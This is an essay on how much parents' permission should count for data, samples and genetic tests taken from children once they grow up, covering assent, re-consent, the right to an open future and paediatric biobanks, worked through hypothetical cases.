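# Whose preferences should AI systems honour when data subjects could not yet consent

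## Parents' permission, the child's agreement and the grown person's consent

Parents give permission for data to be collected about children who are too young to decide for themselves, and the data are often kept after the children grow up. A hospital may still hold a newborn's blood sample thirty years later, and a film of a baby learning to talk may be used to train an AI model. How much should the parents' permission count once the child is old enough to decide for herself? Doctors and ethicists debated a version of this question, about medical treatment and stored tissue, well before software developers faced it, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from that earlier debate.

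In a hypothetical case, a university lab films a one-year-old named Ruth at home to study how infants learn words, and her parents give written permission. At ten, Ruth hears about the films and tells her parents that she doesn't mind scientists watching them but would hate anyone at school to see them. At twenty, she finds out that the lab has shared the films with a company that trains speech software. She objects and wants the company to stop using them.

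Ruth is the data subject, the person the data are about. Her parents gave proxy consent, which is permission on behalf of a child who cannot legally consent. At ten she could give assent, a child's own agreement, which researchers seek alongside proxy consent but which lacks its legal force. Refusing would have been dissent. At twenty she is the grown person, the adult the child in the data has become. If the lab approaches her to explain what it holds and ask what should happen to it, that is re-contact, and a yes from her would be consent at majority. If she watched the films and was glad that her parents had signed, that would be retrospective endorsement, later approval by the person for whom someone else decided.

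### What valid consent requires

Nir Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, describes consent as one person's agreement to another's doing something to her, under a certain description. Ruth's parents agreed to filming under the description "a study of how infants learn words". Training commercial speech software falls under a different description, so it is unclear whether the form covers this use, apart from the question of whose agreement it recorded.

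For consent to be valid, the person must also be in a position to give it. *Decision-Making Capacity*, by Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a four-part checklist that health professionals often use: the person has the capacity to decide, has received the relevant information, understands it, and chooses voluntarily. To have capacity, she must be able to express a choice, understand the facts, appreciate that they apply to her, and reason with them. A one-year-old can push a camera away, which expresses something, but she lacks the other abilities. She doesn't know what a recording is, let alone that people could watch it in twenty years.

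Hawkins and Charland count infants among the easy cases, because pretending that infants can decide does not help them. They add that someone who lacks capacity may still have wishes, which matter to how others should treat her. If Ruth screams whenever the camera comes out, the lab has a reason to stop, even though her screaming does not count as refusing consent under the checklist.

How much a parent can do in the child's place depends on what consent is for. Eyal examines seven rationales for consent, including protection from harm, autonomy, the prevention of abuse, and trust, and finds difficulties with each. A careful parent can serve some of these purposes. For example, if consent is meant to protect people from reckless or dishonest researchers, a parent who reads the form and asks awkward questions gives a baby much of the protection that consent gives an adult. But no parent can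 stand in for the child if consent is meant to let people run their own lives. In *When Children Become Adults*, a paper on tissue collections, Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2016) similarly hold that parents cannot exercise a child's autonomy, though they can protect the autonomy she will have later.

### How a proxy may decide

When a patient cannot decide, the law has two main standards for the proxy who decides instead. Under substituted judgement, the proxy tries to make the choice the patient would have made if able, and under best interests, the proxy chooses what would be good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains and then criticises the orthodox view, which ranks these standards. On that view, a proxy should follow the patient's written instructions if she left any, otherwise work out her choice from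 her past decisions and values, and use best interests only if that is impossible. This ranking suits an adult with dementia, who has made decades of choices, but a baby has made none, so her proxy has to use best interests.

Strictly applied, the best interests standard requires a proxy to choose whatever brings the child the highest net benefit. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, pointed out that nobody holds parents to this. He takes his own children in the car when he fetches his morning coffee, which exposes them to a measurable risk that does not benefit them, and few people would say he does wrong. The law also doesn't require parents to pay for college. People also disagree about what is best for a child. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their child may sincerely believe that her salvation is at stake.

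Diekema instead proposes a harm threshold, under which the state may overrule parents only when their decision places the child at significant risk of serious preventable harm. He sets eight conditions for intervention, including that the harm is imminent and that no less intrusive option would prevent it.

The two standards are compatible because they serve different purposes. Salter (2026), in *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, separates the guidance that parents should follow from the conditions under which outsiders may intervene. Parents should promote the child's interests while balancing them against other obligations, whereas the harm threshold is a test for the state. In 2022 Salter, Diekema and fifteen other scholars met to look for common ground and arrived at six recommendations that combine the two standards. Under these recommendations, which Rotermund lists in *SLU Ethicists,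 Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions*, parents get "wide, but not unlimited, discretion", and clinicians should call in the state only if gentler measures have failed and the child faces serious imminent harm or goes without a basic necessity. Saunders (2020), however, accepts that literal best interests is not the working standard for intervention but rejects the harm threshold as its replacement.

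The study does little or nothing for Ruth herself, so parents who strictly maximised her good would have had no particular reason to sign. Under a harm threshold, signing was well within their discretion. But that threshold is awkward to apply to data. Diekema was writing about parents who refuse treatment for a sick child, where a doctor can say roughly what will happen and how soon. Harm from a film like Ruth's will hardly ever look imminent when the parents sign, because it may come fifteen years later, through a use that nobody had thought of at the time.

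The best-interests standard has the same problem. In *Children and the Data Cycle*, written at UNICEF's research office, Berman and Albright (2017) argue that unknown future applications of data make any assessment of a child's best interests "difficult – if not impossible". Both standards require a forecast of how the data will be used, and Ruth's parents had very little to base one on. A lab can make the forecast easier by promising to use the films only for a stated purpose.

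### Why nobody can work out what an infant would choose

At one, Ruth had no settled values from which to work out what she would have wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on substitute decisions, the idea of reconstructing the individual's own point of view "does not even coherently apply" to infants. Diekema likewise concludes that no proxy can reasonably "don the mental mantle of the incompetent", as a court put it, for a young child.

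By the age of ten, Ruth cared who saw her, though she could not yet weigh up a data-sharing agreement. The encyclopedia entry calls this kind of caring a starting point for a decision. If the lab had asked her parents that year about a new use of the films, they could have reasoned from what she cared about, and a good best-interests decision would have looked a lot like substituted judgement. It would still not have been her autonomous choice, since she had never been able to make one. Her parents could also have set her view aside if following it would have damaged something else she valued more.

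The parents of a one-year-old such as Ruth could try to predict what she will endorse at twenty, but they can only go on what adults in general tend to think and what their own family is like. They would be guessing about an average adult rather than about Ruth in particular. They will also influence what she comes to endorse, since a family that films everything may well raise a daughter who doesn't mind being filmed.

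Better prediction would not obviously turn the guess into consent. Eyal imagines adult patients who refuse a treatment although reliable algorithms predict that they would be glad to have had it. The law honours such refusals, which infants cannot make, and honouring them would be hard to justify if consent served only to protect patients.

Salter has a different worry about focusing on the future adult. She warns against a "deficit model" that puts the future adult ahead of the present child and neglects the goods of childhood. If the filming spoils Ruth's afternoons, that counts against it, whatever she thinks of the films when she is twenty.

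### Assent, dissent and a first consent

US research regulations define assent as a child's "affirmative agreement" (eCFR, *§ 46.402 Definitions*, 1983), and a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The regulations call the parents' agreement "permission" rather than "consent".

A child's agreement authorises nothing by itself, but her refusal can keep her out of a study. The University of Michigan tells its researchers, citing the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), that where the ethics board reviewing a study requires assent, a child who dissents cannot take part, even if her parents have given permission. Outside research, the child's opinion usually has a softer role that grows as she matures, as the technical report *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016) describes. Salter wants clinicians to go beyond "mere assent" by using play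 and drawing as well as talk to find out what children think, and by letting those views have some effect on the decision.

In most US states, parental permissions for research "lose their validity" when the child turns eighteen, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *Consent Guidance When Turning the Age of Majority* (2025). The hospital tells its researchers to "re-consent" anyone still active in a study. OHRP's federal guidance, *What happens if a child reaches the legal age of consent*, likewise states that earlier permission and assent are not equivalent to the new adult's own informed consent. This holds even when the researchers never meet her again and only go on analysing data that identify her, as films of Ruth's face surely would.

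Giesbertz and colleagues call the usual term, "re-consent", a misnomer because the child never consented in the first place. If Ruth objects at twenty, a lab can't fairly complain that she has changed her mind, because it was her parents who gave permission. Correcting the term doesn't settle what a lab should do when a grown person gets the letter and never replies. Giesbertz and colleagues would let a tissue collection carry on in that case.

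### Four answers

One answer to Ruth is that her parents' decision stands. Somebody had to decide when she was one year old, and Diekema gives reasons for leaving such decisions to parents: they usually know the child best and care most about her, and families need room to live by their own values. The lab also built years of work on a permission that was valid when her parents gave it.

Others hold that the grown person's wish overrides the parents' decision. Ruth's parents decided only because she could not. Now she can, and the films about her are still in use. Eyal notes that an adult who has repeatedly agreed to a medical intervention may still call it off, and it would be odd if Ruth were more tightly bound by an agreement that other people made.

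A third camp would postpone the decision until the child is grown. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that some choices must stay available for the adults they will become. Giesbertz and colleagues derive from it a rule against making unnecessary irrevocable decisions on a child's behalf. If nothing is lost by leaving the films in a locked archive until Ruth is eighteen, nobody needs to guess what she will want.

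Another view is that the decision should depend on how the use affects people's interests, including the public's, rather than on what the parents or Ruth want. Research on stored data and samples can lead to treatments that benefit everyone, and consent may be a poor safeguard where the main danger is a security breach, a risk few individuals could assess. Existing practice partly accommodates this view. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Obtaining Informed Consent from Adults Who Were Children When Enrolled* (2025) allows an ethics board to waive the grown participant's consent if the continuing risk to her is minimal and the research could not practicably continue otherwise.

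### Use of the data and behaviour towards the person

Ruth objects to what others do with the films. A person can also have wishes about how a system behaves towards her, and these are easy to confuse with wishes about data. Suppose that when Ruth was ten, her parents set up a chat assistant for the family, told it not to discuss certain subjects with her, and let it build a profile of what she liked. At twenty, she may want it to drop the restrictions and stop treating her as a girl who loves horses.

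Ruth could want this and still be happy for the films of her childhood to train speech software, or she could want the films deleted and have no complaint about the assistant. Granting one wish does not grant the other, since a company could delete all the films and still sell her an assistant that talks down to her.

The same records can underlie both. Berman and Albright describe how organisations may use childhood data to assemble digital identities that the person doesn't know about, and how these can affect what she pays for services and whether she gets a job. Preference learning infers what someone wants from her choices, ratings or instructions so that a system can act on it, which means old data shapes the system's present behaviour even more directly.

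The four answers also apply differently to the two sorts of wish. Films can stay in an archive until Ruth is old enough to decide about them, but an assistant talking to a ten-year-old has to respond in some way immediately. Once Ruth is grown, the assistant's developer can let her change the settings while she is using it, whereas the company that holds the films may have only a form from nineteen years ago to rely on.

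## Genetic tests in childhood and the right to an open future

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins in middle age, gets steadily worse and has no cure. Each child of a parent with the faulty gene has a one in two chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show at any age whether they have. Suppose a woman who carries the gene asks a clinic to test her son Daniel, who is four and healthy. A positive result would not lead to earlier treatment, but she lies awake wondering and wants to know what to plan for.

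If the clinic refuses the test, Daniel can decide as an adult whether to have it. If it agrees, somebody will know the result from then on, and once Daniel has heard it he can't go back to not knowing. Many people would rather not know. Only about a fifth of adults at risk of Huntington's choose to take the test, and *Pediatric predictive testing to inform preimplantation genetic testing* (2025) puts the figure for inherited cancer risks at about 41%. These figures don't measure how people would feel about a test their parents had already arranged, but they make it hard for Daniel's mother to say that he would obviously want to know.

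Professional bodies mostly tell clinics to wait in cases like this. Much of their reasoning comes from the right to an open future, which Feinberg set out in 1980 while discussing a dispute about schools.

### Rights in trust

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned Amish parents who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until age sixteen. The parents argued that secular education went against their religious, agricultural way of life and could eventually end it, as Lee recounts in *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* (2025). The US Supreme Court sided with the parents.

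Feinberg thought the Amish were severely narrowing their children's choice of life and career. He had more sympathy with a separate opinion by Justice White, who also voted for the parents but stressed the state's interest in preparing children for lives they might later choose. Some of these children would grow up wanting to leave the farm and would need the schooling they had missed. Asking the children at fourteen would not have resolved this worry, since a child who is delighted to leave school may regret it as an adult.

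Feinberg sorted rights by who holds them to explain what anyone could owe to an adult who doesn't exist yet, a scheme Millum sets out in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014). Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Other rights, like the free exercise of religion, belong only to people who can run their own lives. Children have rights to food and care because they depend on adults. They also have what Feinberg called "rights-in-trust", which are adult freedoms that others must save for them until they are old enough to use them.

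A right can be violated before its holder is able to use it. Feinberg's example is a two-month-old baby, who cannot walk and so has no use yet for the right to walk down a public pavement. Someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate that right years in advance. Feinberg called the whole set of such rights the right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) compares them to property in escrow, which a trustee guards partly against the child himself.

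Feinberg accepted that protecting the future adult can mean refusing what the child wants now. He also denied that there is a sharp line between child and adult, since any child past infancy is already an adult in some respects. He left the scope of the right open, writing that it is plausible "only in some, not all respects". Jorgensen, Athéa and Masson (2024), in *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, take this as a sign that he was vague on purpose. Elsewhere he wrote as though children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible, and his readers have disagreed ever since about which view he held.

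### How the argument became a rule to wait

The rule against testing children like Daniel came before most of the philosophy. *Predictive Genetic Testing of Children for Adult-Onset Conditions* (Fenwick, Plantinga and colleagues, 2016) reports that the UK Clinical Genetics Society published guidelines in 1994 and two American societies followed in 1995. The American societies worried chiefly about psychological harm. A child might grow up burdened by the prospect of a disease, or his family might treat him as sick decades before he was.

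The bioethicist Dena Davis gave a different justification for the rule. Genetic counsellors try not to steer their clients, and a counsellor who turns down Daniel's mother for Daniel's own good appears to be steering her. In *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Davis (1997) argued that such disputes set the parent's autonomy against the child's future autonomy, and that counsellors are wrong to treat them as conflicts between the parent's autonomy and the child's welfare. On her account, the counsellor can refuse because she cares about Daniel's choices as much as his mother's, without claiming to know better than his mother what will make him happy.

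Applied to Daniel, the argument has five steps:

1. Adults are entitled to decide whether to learn their own genetic risks.
2. Daniel can't decide this at four, but he will probably be able to at eighteen.
3. A test now would take the decision for him, and nobody could undo it.
4. Waiting costs him no medical benefit.
5. So the clinic should wait until he can decide.

The fourth step explains why guidelines make exceptions for some inherited heart-rhythm disorders and hormone-gland cancers. These call for action in childhood, so doctors may test for them at once. Waiting fourteen years would let a child choose for himself whether to know, but he might die as a result.

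The third step is weaker than it looks. The clinic would give the result to Daniel's mother, and if she said nothing, he could still choose at eighteen whether to hear it. But others in his family would already know, and if the result was bad, his mother might not be able to hide it for fourteen years. Even if she did, he would have lost the option of nobody knowing.

Later guidelines have softened the rule. Fenwick and colleagues report that American statements from 2013 and 2015 accept predictive testing in some circumstances, such as to relieve a parent's anxiety, which shifts the focus from the future adult to the present child and family. New Zealand still doesn't test children for adult-onset conditions. In *Rethinking the Rule Against Testing Children for Adult-Onset Conditions*, Johnston (2024) traces that country's rule to the right to an open future and asks whether a principle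 with specifically Western roots should be changed.

### Can anyone keep a childhood open?

In *The child's right to an open future?*, the philosopher Claudia Mills (2003) doubts that parents can give a child an open future at all, because no upbringing is neutral. A child who spends weekends at swimming competitions misses orchestra practice, and a child who samples everything never goes deep into anything. There is also no way to count the options that are left. A suburban childhood makes it hard to become Amish, just as an Amish childhood makes it hard to become a surgeon, and it isn't clear by what measure the suburban child has more futures. Resnik and Vorhaus (2006), in *Genetic modification and genetic determinism*, raise a similar difficulty about comparing the possible futures of a genetically modified child.

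In the main published answer to Mills, *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, Lotz (2006) gives up on counting a child's options and holds that parents owe the child a range of feasible and valuable options, along with the skills to think critically about them. This is sensible, though people who disagree about which lives are valuable will disagree about whether a given range is good enough.

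We don't have to compare whole lives to see that testing Daniel at four removes one particular choice, which waiting would leave with him. Mills could answer that waiting also closes off a possibility, since Daniel can then never grow up having always known, and perhaps people who learn early adjust better. If they do, that counts in favour of testing. But the adult Daniel could never have chosen to have always known, so his mother takes no decision away from him by waiting. She may be depriving him of a benefit, but that is a question about his welfare.

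### Does the right exist?

Millum's objections are more fundamental because he asks what the right is based on. He thinks the example of cutting off a baby's legs is misleading in two ways. First, the amputation violates the baby's present right to an intact body, and would be monstrous even if nobody expected him ever to walk. Second, it destroys a capacity, whereas most arguments about open futures concern particular options, and being able to walk doesn't entitle someone to every possible walk.

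Millum then reconstructs a more formal argument. Adults have a right to make certain choices, so others may not make those choices for them. A child will have the same right as an adult, so others may not make those choices for him now. Millum argues that the last step fails because respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides at the time. If Amitabh agrees today to lend his pen, the borrower may take it, even if Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. Daniel, at four, has no autonomous decision for others to respect.

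Feinberg's view has some merit. Suppose Daniel's grandfather left a sealed letter for him to open at eighteen, and an aunt burns it when he is four. She has plainly wronged the young man who will never read it, even though he hadn't yet made a decision for her to override. The pen is different because Amitabh is there to speak for himself. When the person entitled to decide can't speak for himself yet but will be able to later, his lack of a view today doesn't make it all right to take the decision away from him.

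Millum could reply that the aunt wronged Daniel by destroying something that belonged to him, or by setting back his interests, and that appealing to an open future adds nothing. This roughly follows his argument in *No right to an open future* (2025) that where claims about an open future are justified, the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights already justify them. Genetic testing for adult-onset disorders is one of the paper's two examples.

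Millum's argument is hard to fault as philosophy, but it changes less in practice than one might expect. A clinic can still defer Daniel's test because he has a strong interest in deciding for himself, without settling whether this interest amounts to a special right. But if Millum is right, someone who wants to leave a choice until the child is grown has to explain why that choice matters, rather than just cite Feinberg.

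Millum is most persuasive when he argues against the view that parents must keep as many of their child's options open as they can. If this means parents must provide those options, it would bankrupt them. An adult has the right to publish a newspaper, for example, but no one thinks parents must give every eighteen-year-old the means to do so. If it means only that parents must not close options off, it would still rule out ordinary decisions. Millum imagines a father, Graeme, who turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter, although a local sect admits only people who were baptised as infants. Graeme has permanently closed off an option for his daughter, but few would say he has violated her rights.

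Millum finds a moderate version of the right much more plausible, on which children are owed some reasonable range of skills and options. But he objects that Feinberg never says which options belong in that range.

### Testing can open options too

Garrett, Lantos and Biesecker challenge the rule for genetic tests in *Rethinking the "open future" argument* (2019). They argue that a child has an important interest in an open future, but that this interest should not be treated as a right. In their view, parents and doctors may weigh it against other interests, and testing is permissible in principle if it does more good than harm overall.

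A test result can give people more options. A young woman who has known for years about an inherited cancer risk can plan when to have children and when to start screening, and a family that expects to care for a disabled adult can save for that care. A negative result could free Daniel from years of dread. If openness is what matters, someone has to consider the options a result creates as well as those it takes away.

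The best reply is that Daniel can get most of these benefits by choosing to take the test himself at eighteen. If he does so before he has chosen a career or had children, he will have nearly all the benefits of knowing, whereas an early test can't be undone. So the advantages that should count in favour of testing at four are the ones that would be lost by waiting until eighteen, such as a calmer mother or a family that has had time to save. Those advantages are real and sometimes large, but they are partly his mother's, which is why the deferral rule requires her to give reasons.

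Testing can also limit a child's later options. US law bars health insurers from using genetic results against people, but the protection doesn't extend to life, disability or long-term care insurance. A positive result in Daniel's file could count against him if he applies for those policies.

The 2025 case report on predictive testing concludes that the evidence doesn't support the fear that psychological harm is common. This removes much of the original American reason for waiting, so the case for waiting now depends more on the argument from autonomy. The evidence calls for a little caution, though, because clinics have refused most requests to test young children for diseases like Huntington's. There are therefore few tested children to study, and those who were tested may come from unusually well-prepared families.

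### What clinicians do when parents ask

Fenwick and colleagues interviewed 34 British health professionals who had dealt with requests like this. Thirteen were genetic counsellors, thirteen were consultant geneticists, and the rest worked in other fields, such as paediatrics. Nearly everyone supported the principle of protecting the child's future choice, but some applied it much more strictly than others. One counsellor's service gave a "categorical no" to any predictive test for a child under sixteen, while other professionals treated the guidelines as advice.

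Some of them thought that most adults wouldn't mind having been tested as children. One consultant guessed that it would be no great issue for 95% of them but worried about the other 5%, asking "how big an issue is it going to be for them" and adding that nobody knows.

The 95% figure was one doctor's impression and did not come from a survey of people tested in childhood. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that clinics should test every child whose parents ask. A clinic can't tell in advance which children will mind having been tested, and those who do can't get their choice back, whereas the others could have the test later. Later approval by a large majority is therefore weaker evidence for testing in childhood than it sounds, at least where waiting does little harm. If waiting would do serious harm to the 95%, testing could easily be the better choice.

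In practice the professionals often avoided a straight yes or no by discussing when to test rather than whether to, and what a result would mean for the child and the family. Many parents then decided to wait. If parents still wanted the test after a detailed discussion, most of the professionals said they would provide it. Their reasons were similar to Garrett's. Some parents were too anxious to sleep or to bond with a baby, or were already treating a healthy child as ill, and a family they refused might go to a commercial laboratory that offered no counselling.

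The interviewees were volunteers describing their own practice, and Fenwick and colleagues don't claim that the findings generalise. Still, the interviews suggest that the deferral rule works largely by making parents stop and talk. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson (2018), in *Ethics in genetic counselling*, similarly recommend that counsellors take clients through "what if" scenarios before the clients commit themselves. Fenwick and colleagues worry that such conversations will be harder once genome sequencing is routine and less experienced doctors are ordering it.

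### When the result turns up uninvited

Daniel's mother asked about one disease, but sequencing a whole genome can reveal risks that nobody asked about. This happened in the BabySeq Project, an American trial that compared newborns given genome sequencing with newborns given only ordinary care. The researchers had planned to report only conditions that begin in childhood. Then they found a variant in one newborn's BRCA2 gene that raises the risk of breast, ovarian and some other cancers in adulthood.

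The researchers' protocol did not allow them to tell the family about the baby's variant, which raised the risk of disease in adulthood. But a baby usually inherits such a variant from a parent, who might already be in danger without knowing it. The team consulted its ethics board, which allowed it to tell the family. The researchers then changed the protocol so that parents could agree to receive such results. Among 85 newborns whose parents agreed, three had an adult-onset risk that doctors could act on.

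The deferral argument doesn't work well in this case. Its fourth step may well be true, since the baby might get no medical benefit for decades, but that step covers only the child's own treatment. A mother who learns of her own risk can have screening or surgery, and her child has an interest in her staying alive. The team could perhaps have offered the parents tests without mentioning the baby's result, but an unexplained offer of a BRCA2 test would have revealed most of it. It seems right that the researchers disclosed the result, since the reason was strong enough to justify taking a choice away from the baby.

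American and European geneticists have drawn different conclusions from such findings. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) keeps a list of serious, treatable conditions that laboratories should look for whenever they sequence a patient's genome, including a child's. Its then president, Gail Herman, told Relias Media, in *Ethics at forefront of predictive genetic testing in children*, that the college would not order a single test for one of these adult disorders in a healthy child. It makes an exception when the child's genome is already being sequenced, because the result could benefit the family and possibly the child later. The European Society of Human Genetics is more cautious. *Opportunistic genomic screening. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* (2020) notes that applying the traditional deferral rule here would rule out most of the ACMG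 list for young children.

Newborn sequencing is expanding well beyond trials the size of BabySeq. England's Generation Study set out to sequence 100,000 babies and look for more than 200 rare conditions that appear early in life and have some treatment, but not for adult-onset diseases. In 2025 the British government said it wanted every newborn in England to have genome sequencing within ten years. That year Florida created a five-year pilot programme that parents can opt into, and the US National Institutes of Health funded a project to sequence up to 30,000 newborns through state screening programmes.

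Once a laboratory has sequenced Daniel's genome for one of these programmes, the Huntington's result is in the file whether or not anybody looks, so only reading it can be deferred. A programme can read the parts that matter in childhood and let him decide about the rest when he is grown. The Generation Study plans to ask its participants at sixteen whether it may go on keeping their data. This is an attractive compromise, but it depends on everyone who holds the file in the meantime keeping to it, and it carries a risk of leaks that deferring the test itself would avoid.

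### Which losses last when the data are not genetic

In its modest form, the right to an open future means that nobody should make an irreversible choice for a child if it can wait until she is able to make it. *Is selecting better than modifying?* quotes Feinberg as saying that such decisions should wait until the child is mature "and is legally capable of making them himself". Millum attacks the extravagant, maximal reading, on which adults must keep every option open.

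For data, the maximal reading is useless to anyone who has to run an archive, because it condemns both keeping films and destroying them. Ruth's family let a lab film her learning to talk. Under the maximal reading, her parents should have refused, because filming closed off a life with no such films in it, but they should also have accepted, because refusing would have closed off her chance to see herself at age one. The lab would also be forbidden to delete anything.

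The modest reading gives better advice, partly because it is a rule about timing and doesn't require anyone to decide how many options a child should have. Anyone who uses it still has to answer Millum's challenge by explaining why the choice matters to the grown person. That isn't difficult with Ruth's films, since they show her face and her home, and most adults care who sees them in private moments. It would be much harder with a table of average word counts from a hundred families.

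Deferral has a cost that it doesn't have for Daniel. His genes will be the same at eighteen, so a clinic loses nothing by testing him then. Ruth will only learn to talk once. If the lab waits for her own consent before filming, there will be nothing to film. So the modest reading can't sensibly require everyone to put off recording children. It bears on what happens to the recordings afterwards, much as a newborn programme can sequence a genome at once and leave most of it unread. (The same goes for stored samples, where *Paediatric biobanking for health* warns that parents' choices may have unpredictable consequences decades later.)

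Some of those later uses are much easier to undo than others. If the lab lets a visiting researcher watch the films on its own computers, it can stop doing so the day Ruth objects. The researcher will remember what she saw, but she has no copy to pass on. If the lab sends copies to ten universities under contracts that require deletion on request, it can probably get most of them deleted, provided it keeps a good list and the universities do as they promised. If it puts the films on a public website, it can take down its own copy but has no way to find the others. Publication is the most similar to telling Daniel his result, because neither can be undone.

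Training a model falls somewhere in between. A company that has trained speech software on Ruth's films can withdraw it and train a new version without them, though this may be expensive. That is no longer enough if the company has released the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone may have downloaded them. Ruth's loss also depends on what the model retains. She loses more if it can reproduce her voice than if her films have very slightly changed its estimate of how infants pronounce vowels, although the company could not fully recall the software in either case.

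People who worry about privacy tend to forget that deletion is irreversible too. If Ruth's parents change their minds when she is six and tell the lab to destroy everything, they may be sparing her embarrassment or taking away the only films of her first words. On the modest reading, locking the films away is better than publishing or destroying them, provided the lab can keep them secure. If it can't, the parents will again have to guess what their daughter would want and choose which loss to risk.

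## Samples and health records kept from childhood

Hospitals often keep blood and tissue left over from children's tests for later research. A biobank is a store of such samples, usually linked to the donors' health records. Hartsock, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Waivers of Consent for Pediatric Biobanking*, cite a 2013 survey that found nearly 900 biobanks in the United States, 44% of which held some samples from people under eighteen. A biobank with thousands of young donors has some turning eighteen every week, so it needs a policy and can't put off thinking about their wishes until someone complains, as the lab that filmed Ruth could.

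### One sample at a children's hospital

Suppose a woman takes her son Owen, who is thirteen, and her daughter Tess, who is six, to Boston Children's Hospital for blood tests because both may have an inherited heart condition. While they wait, a research assistant hands her a tablet and asks whether the hospital's biobank may have any leftover blood. *Development of the Precision Link Biobank at Boston Children's Hospital* (Bourgeois, Avillach and colleagues, 2017) describes the consent form, which lets researchers read the children's health records, collect leftover samples from any treatment they have before they turn eighteen, and grow lasting cell lines from those samples. The hospital may also share samples and data with outside researchers and drug companies after removing names. The consent process typically takes less than fifteen minutes, including a short video.

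The mother signs for both children. Tess does not sign, but the assistant talks to Owen and asks him to sign too, because the hospital seeks assent from patients aged thirteen to seventeen.

The biobank waits seven days in case Owen's doctors still need the blood, then freezes it at −80°C under a code number. It can keep the sample indefinitely. Researchers can apply for the sample, which they receive without Owen's name, and nobody tells him when a study uses it. The biobank keeps the key that links the code number to his name.

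When Owen turns eighteen, the hospital needs his own consent to collect new samples or keep reading his health record. If he declines, researchers may still use what the biobank already has. To stop that, he has to withdraw from the biobank altogether, and even then any study that has already received his blood may keep using it.

It is less clear what happens if Owen never replies. According to Bourgeois and colleagues, everything from before his eighteenth birthday stays usable under his mother's permission unless he withdraws. But Kasperbauer and Halverson (2021), in *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, report that when the hospital can't reach someone, it allows no research beyond what it has already shared, which would leave Owen's blood in storage. Perhaps the policy changed between the two papers.

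### When a child's objection counts

Researchers have not always thought that children should take part in such decisions, or in research at all. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi medical experiments, opposed research on children because they could not give voluntary consent. The Belmont Report of 1979, on which US research regulations are based, let children take part with a parent's permission but said researchers should give them "the opportunity to choose to the extent they are able". Kasperbauer and Halverson explain that it also treated a child's objection as authoritative, with exceptions such as when a study offers the only available treatment.

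The exception makes sense for a child with cancer who hates needles. It hardly ever applies to a biobank, because research on stored samples rarely treats the donor. So if Owen shakes his head, his mother's signature should not be enough. *Ethical and deontological aspects of pediatric biobanks* (Cannovo, Guarino and Fedeli, 2020) reports that in Italian practice a minor's refusal outweighs the parent's permission. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should also respect a child's dissent. However, *Determining the state of guidance on pediatric biobanking* (Prince, Then and O'Grady, 2024) found that most international guidance on children's samples is non-binding and that the documents are inconsistent with each other.

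A right to object protects Tess less. She might protest at a needle, but keeping leftover blood doesn't require an extra one, so nothing happens that she could notice and refuse. The same is true of most data about children, so dissent protects them better from unpleasant procedures than from later uses of the results.

Researchers disagree about when to start asking children for assent. Kasperbauer and Halverson mention age five as a possible lower limit for meaningful assent. *Participant engagement and involvement in longitudinal cohort studies*, which looked at studies that follow families for years, found that a few sought assent from age eight or nine, while most began at about twelve or thirteen. In most of the countries involved, young people could consent for themselves from sixteen.

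The materials given to children also vary with age. Kasperbauer and Halverson think teenagers can have materials much like those for adults, but children under twelve need different ones. The University of Michigan's paediatric biobank made an illustrated version of its forms and a game about a child learning about health research. Geisinger, a US health system, gives fifteen- to seventeen-year-olds their own form, on which they can decide to join its genetic programme independently of their parents. Videos have improved adults' understanding of biobanks, but researchers have not yet established whether they do the same for children.

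### How much a twelve-year-old understands

Owen's signature would count for more if he understood the biobank as well as an adult would. McGregor and Ott, whose study Kasperbauer and Halverson describe, tested this with the MacCAT-CR, a standard interview that scores the four abilities that make up decision-making capacity. They found no significant difference in overall capacity between the ages of 12 and 24, after controlling for family affluence and health literacy (how well someone understands medical information). They concluded that biobanks don't need to ask donors who joined as adolescents for consent again at eighteen.

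Other work with the same interview has had broadly similar results. *Key factors in children’s competence to consent to clinical research* describes 161 patients in the Netherlands, aged six to eighteen, who were eligible for studies, most of them randomised trials, so the interview concerned a decision they actually faced. Hartsock and colleagues cite an analysis that found capacity in some children as young as 9.6 years and considered it probable by twelve.

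McGregor and Ott adjusted for health literacy, which may have removed part of the difference that age makes. Hartsock and colleagues report that health literacy is the strongest predictor of whether an adolescent can deliberate well about research, and it presumably improves with age and schooling. If so, the result would mean that a twelve-year-old who knows as much about health as a typical 24-year-old can decide about as well, but most twelve-year-olds probably don't know that much.

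A more serious problem is that the interview measures what Owen can do, but not how much influence he has with his mother sitting next to him. Studies of consent conversations in genetics research have found that parents tend to dominate, while adolescents mostly ask trivial, practical questions. Owen may understand what a biobank is and still sign because his mother's signature is already on the tablet when it reaches him. Kasperbauer and Halverson see this as a reason to ask him again when he is an adult.

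His values may also change. At thirteen he might know that a drug company could use his blood and not care, and at eighteen he might care a lot. Adults change their minds too, and Benjamin Berkman, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and his colleagues have argued that if the point of asking again is to promote autonomy, biobanks should arguably ask several times over a donor's life. That would heavily burden research. But asking at eighteen is different from asking at thirty or forty, because at eighteen Owen can decide for the first time without his mother's consent.

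The capacity studies therefore give good reason to take a teenager's refusal seriously and to explain the research to him properly. They are much weaker evidence for treating his choice as an adult's decision.

### Must a biobank ask at eighteen?

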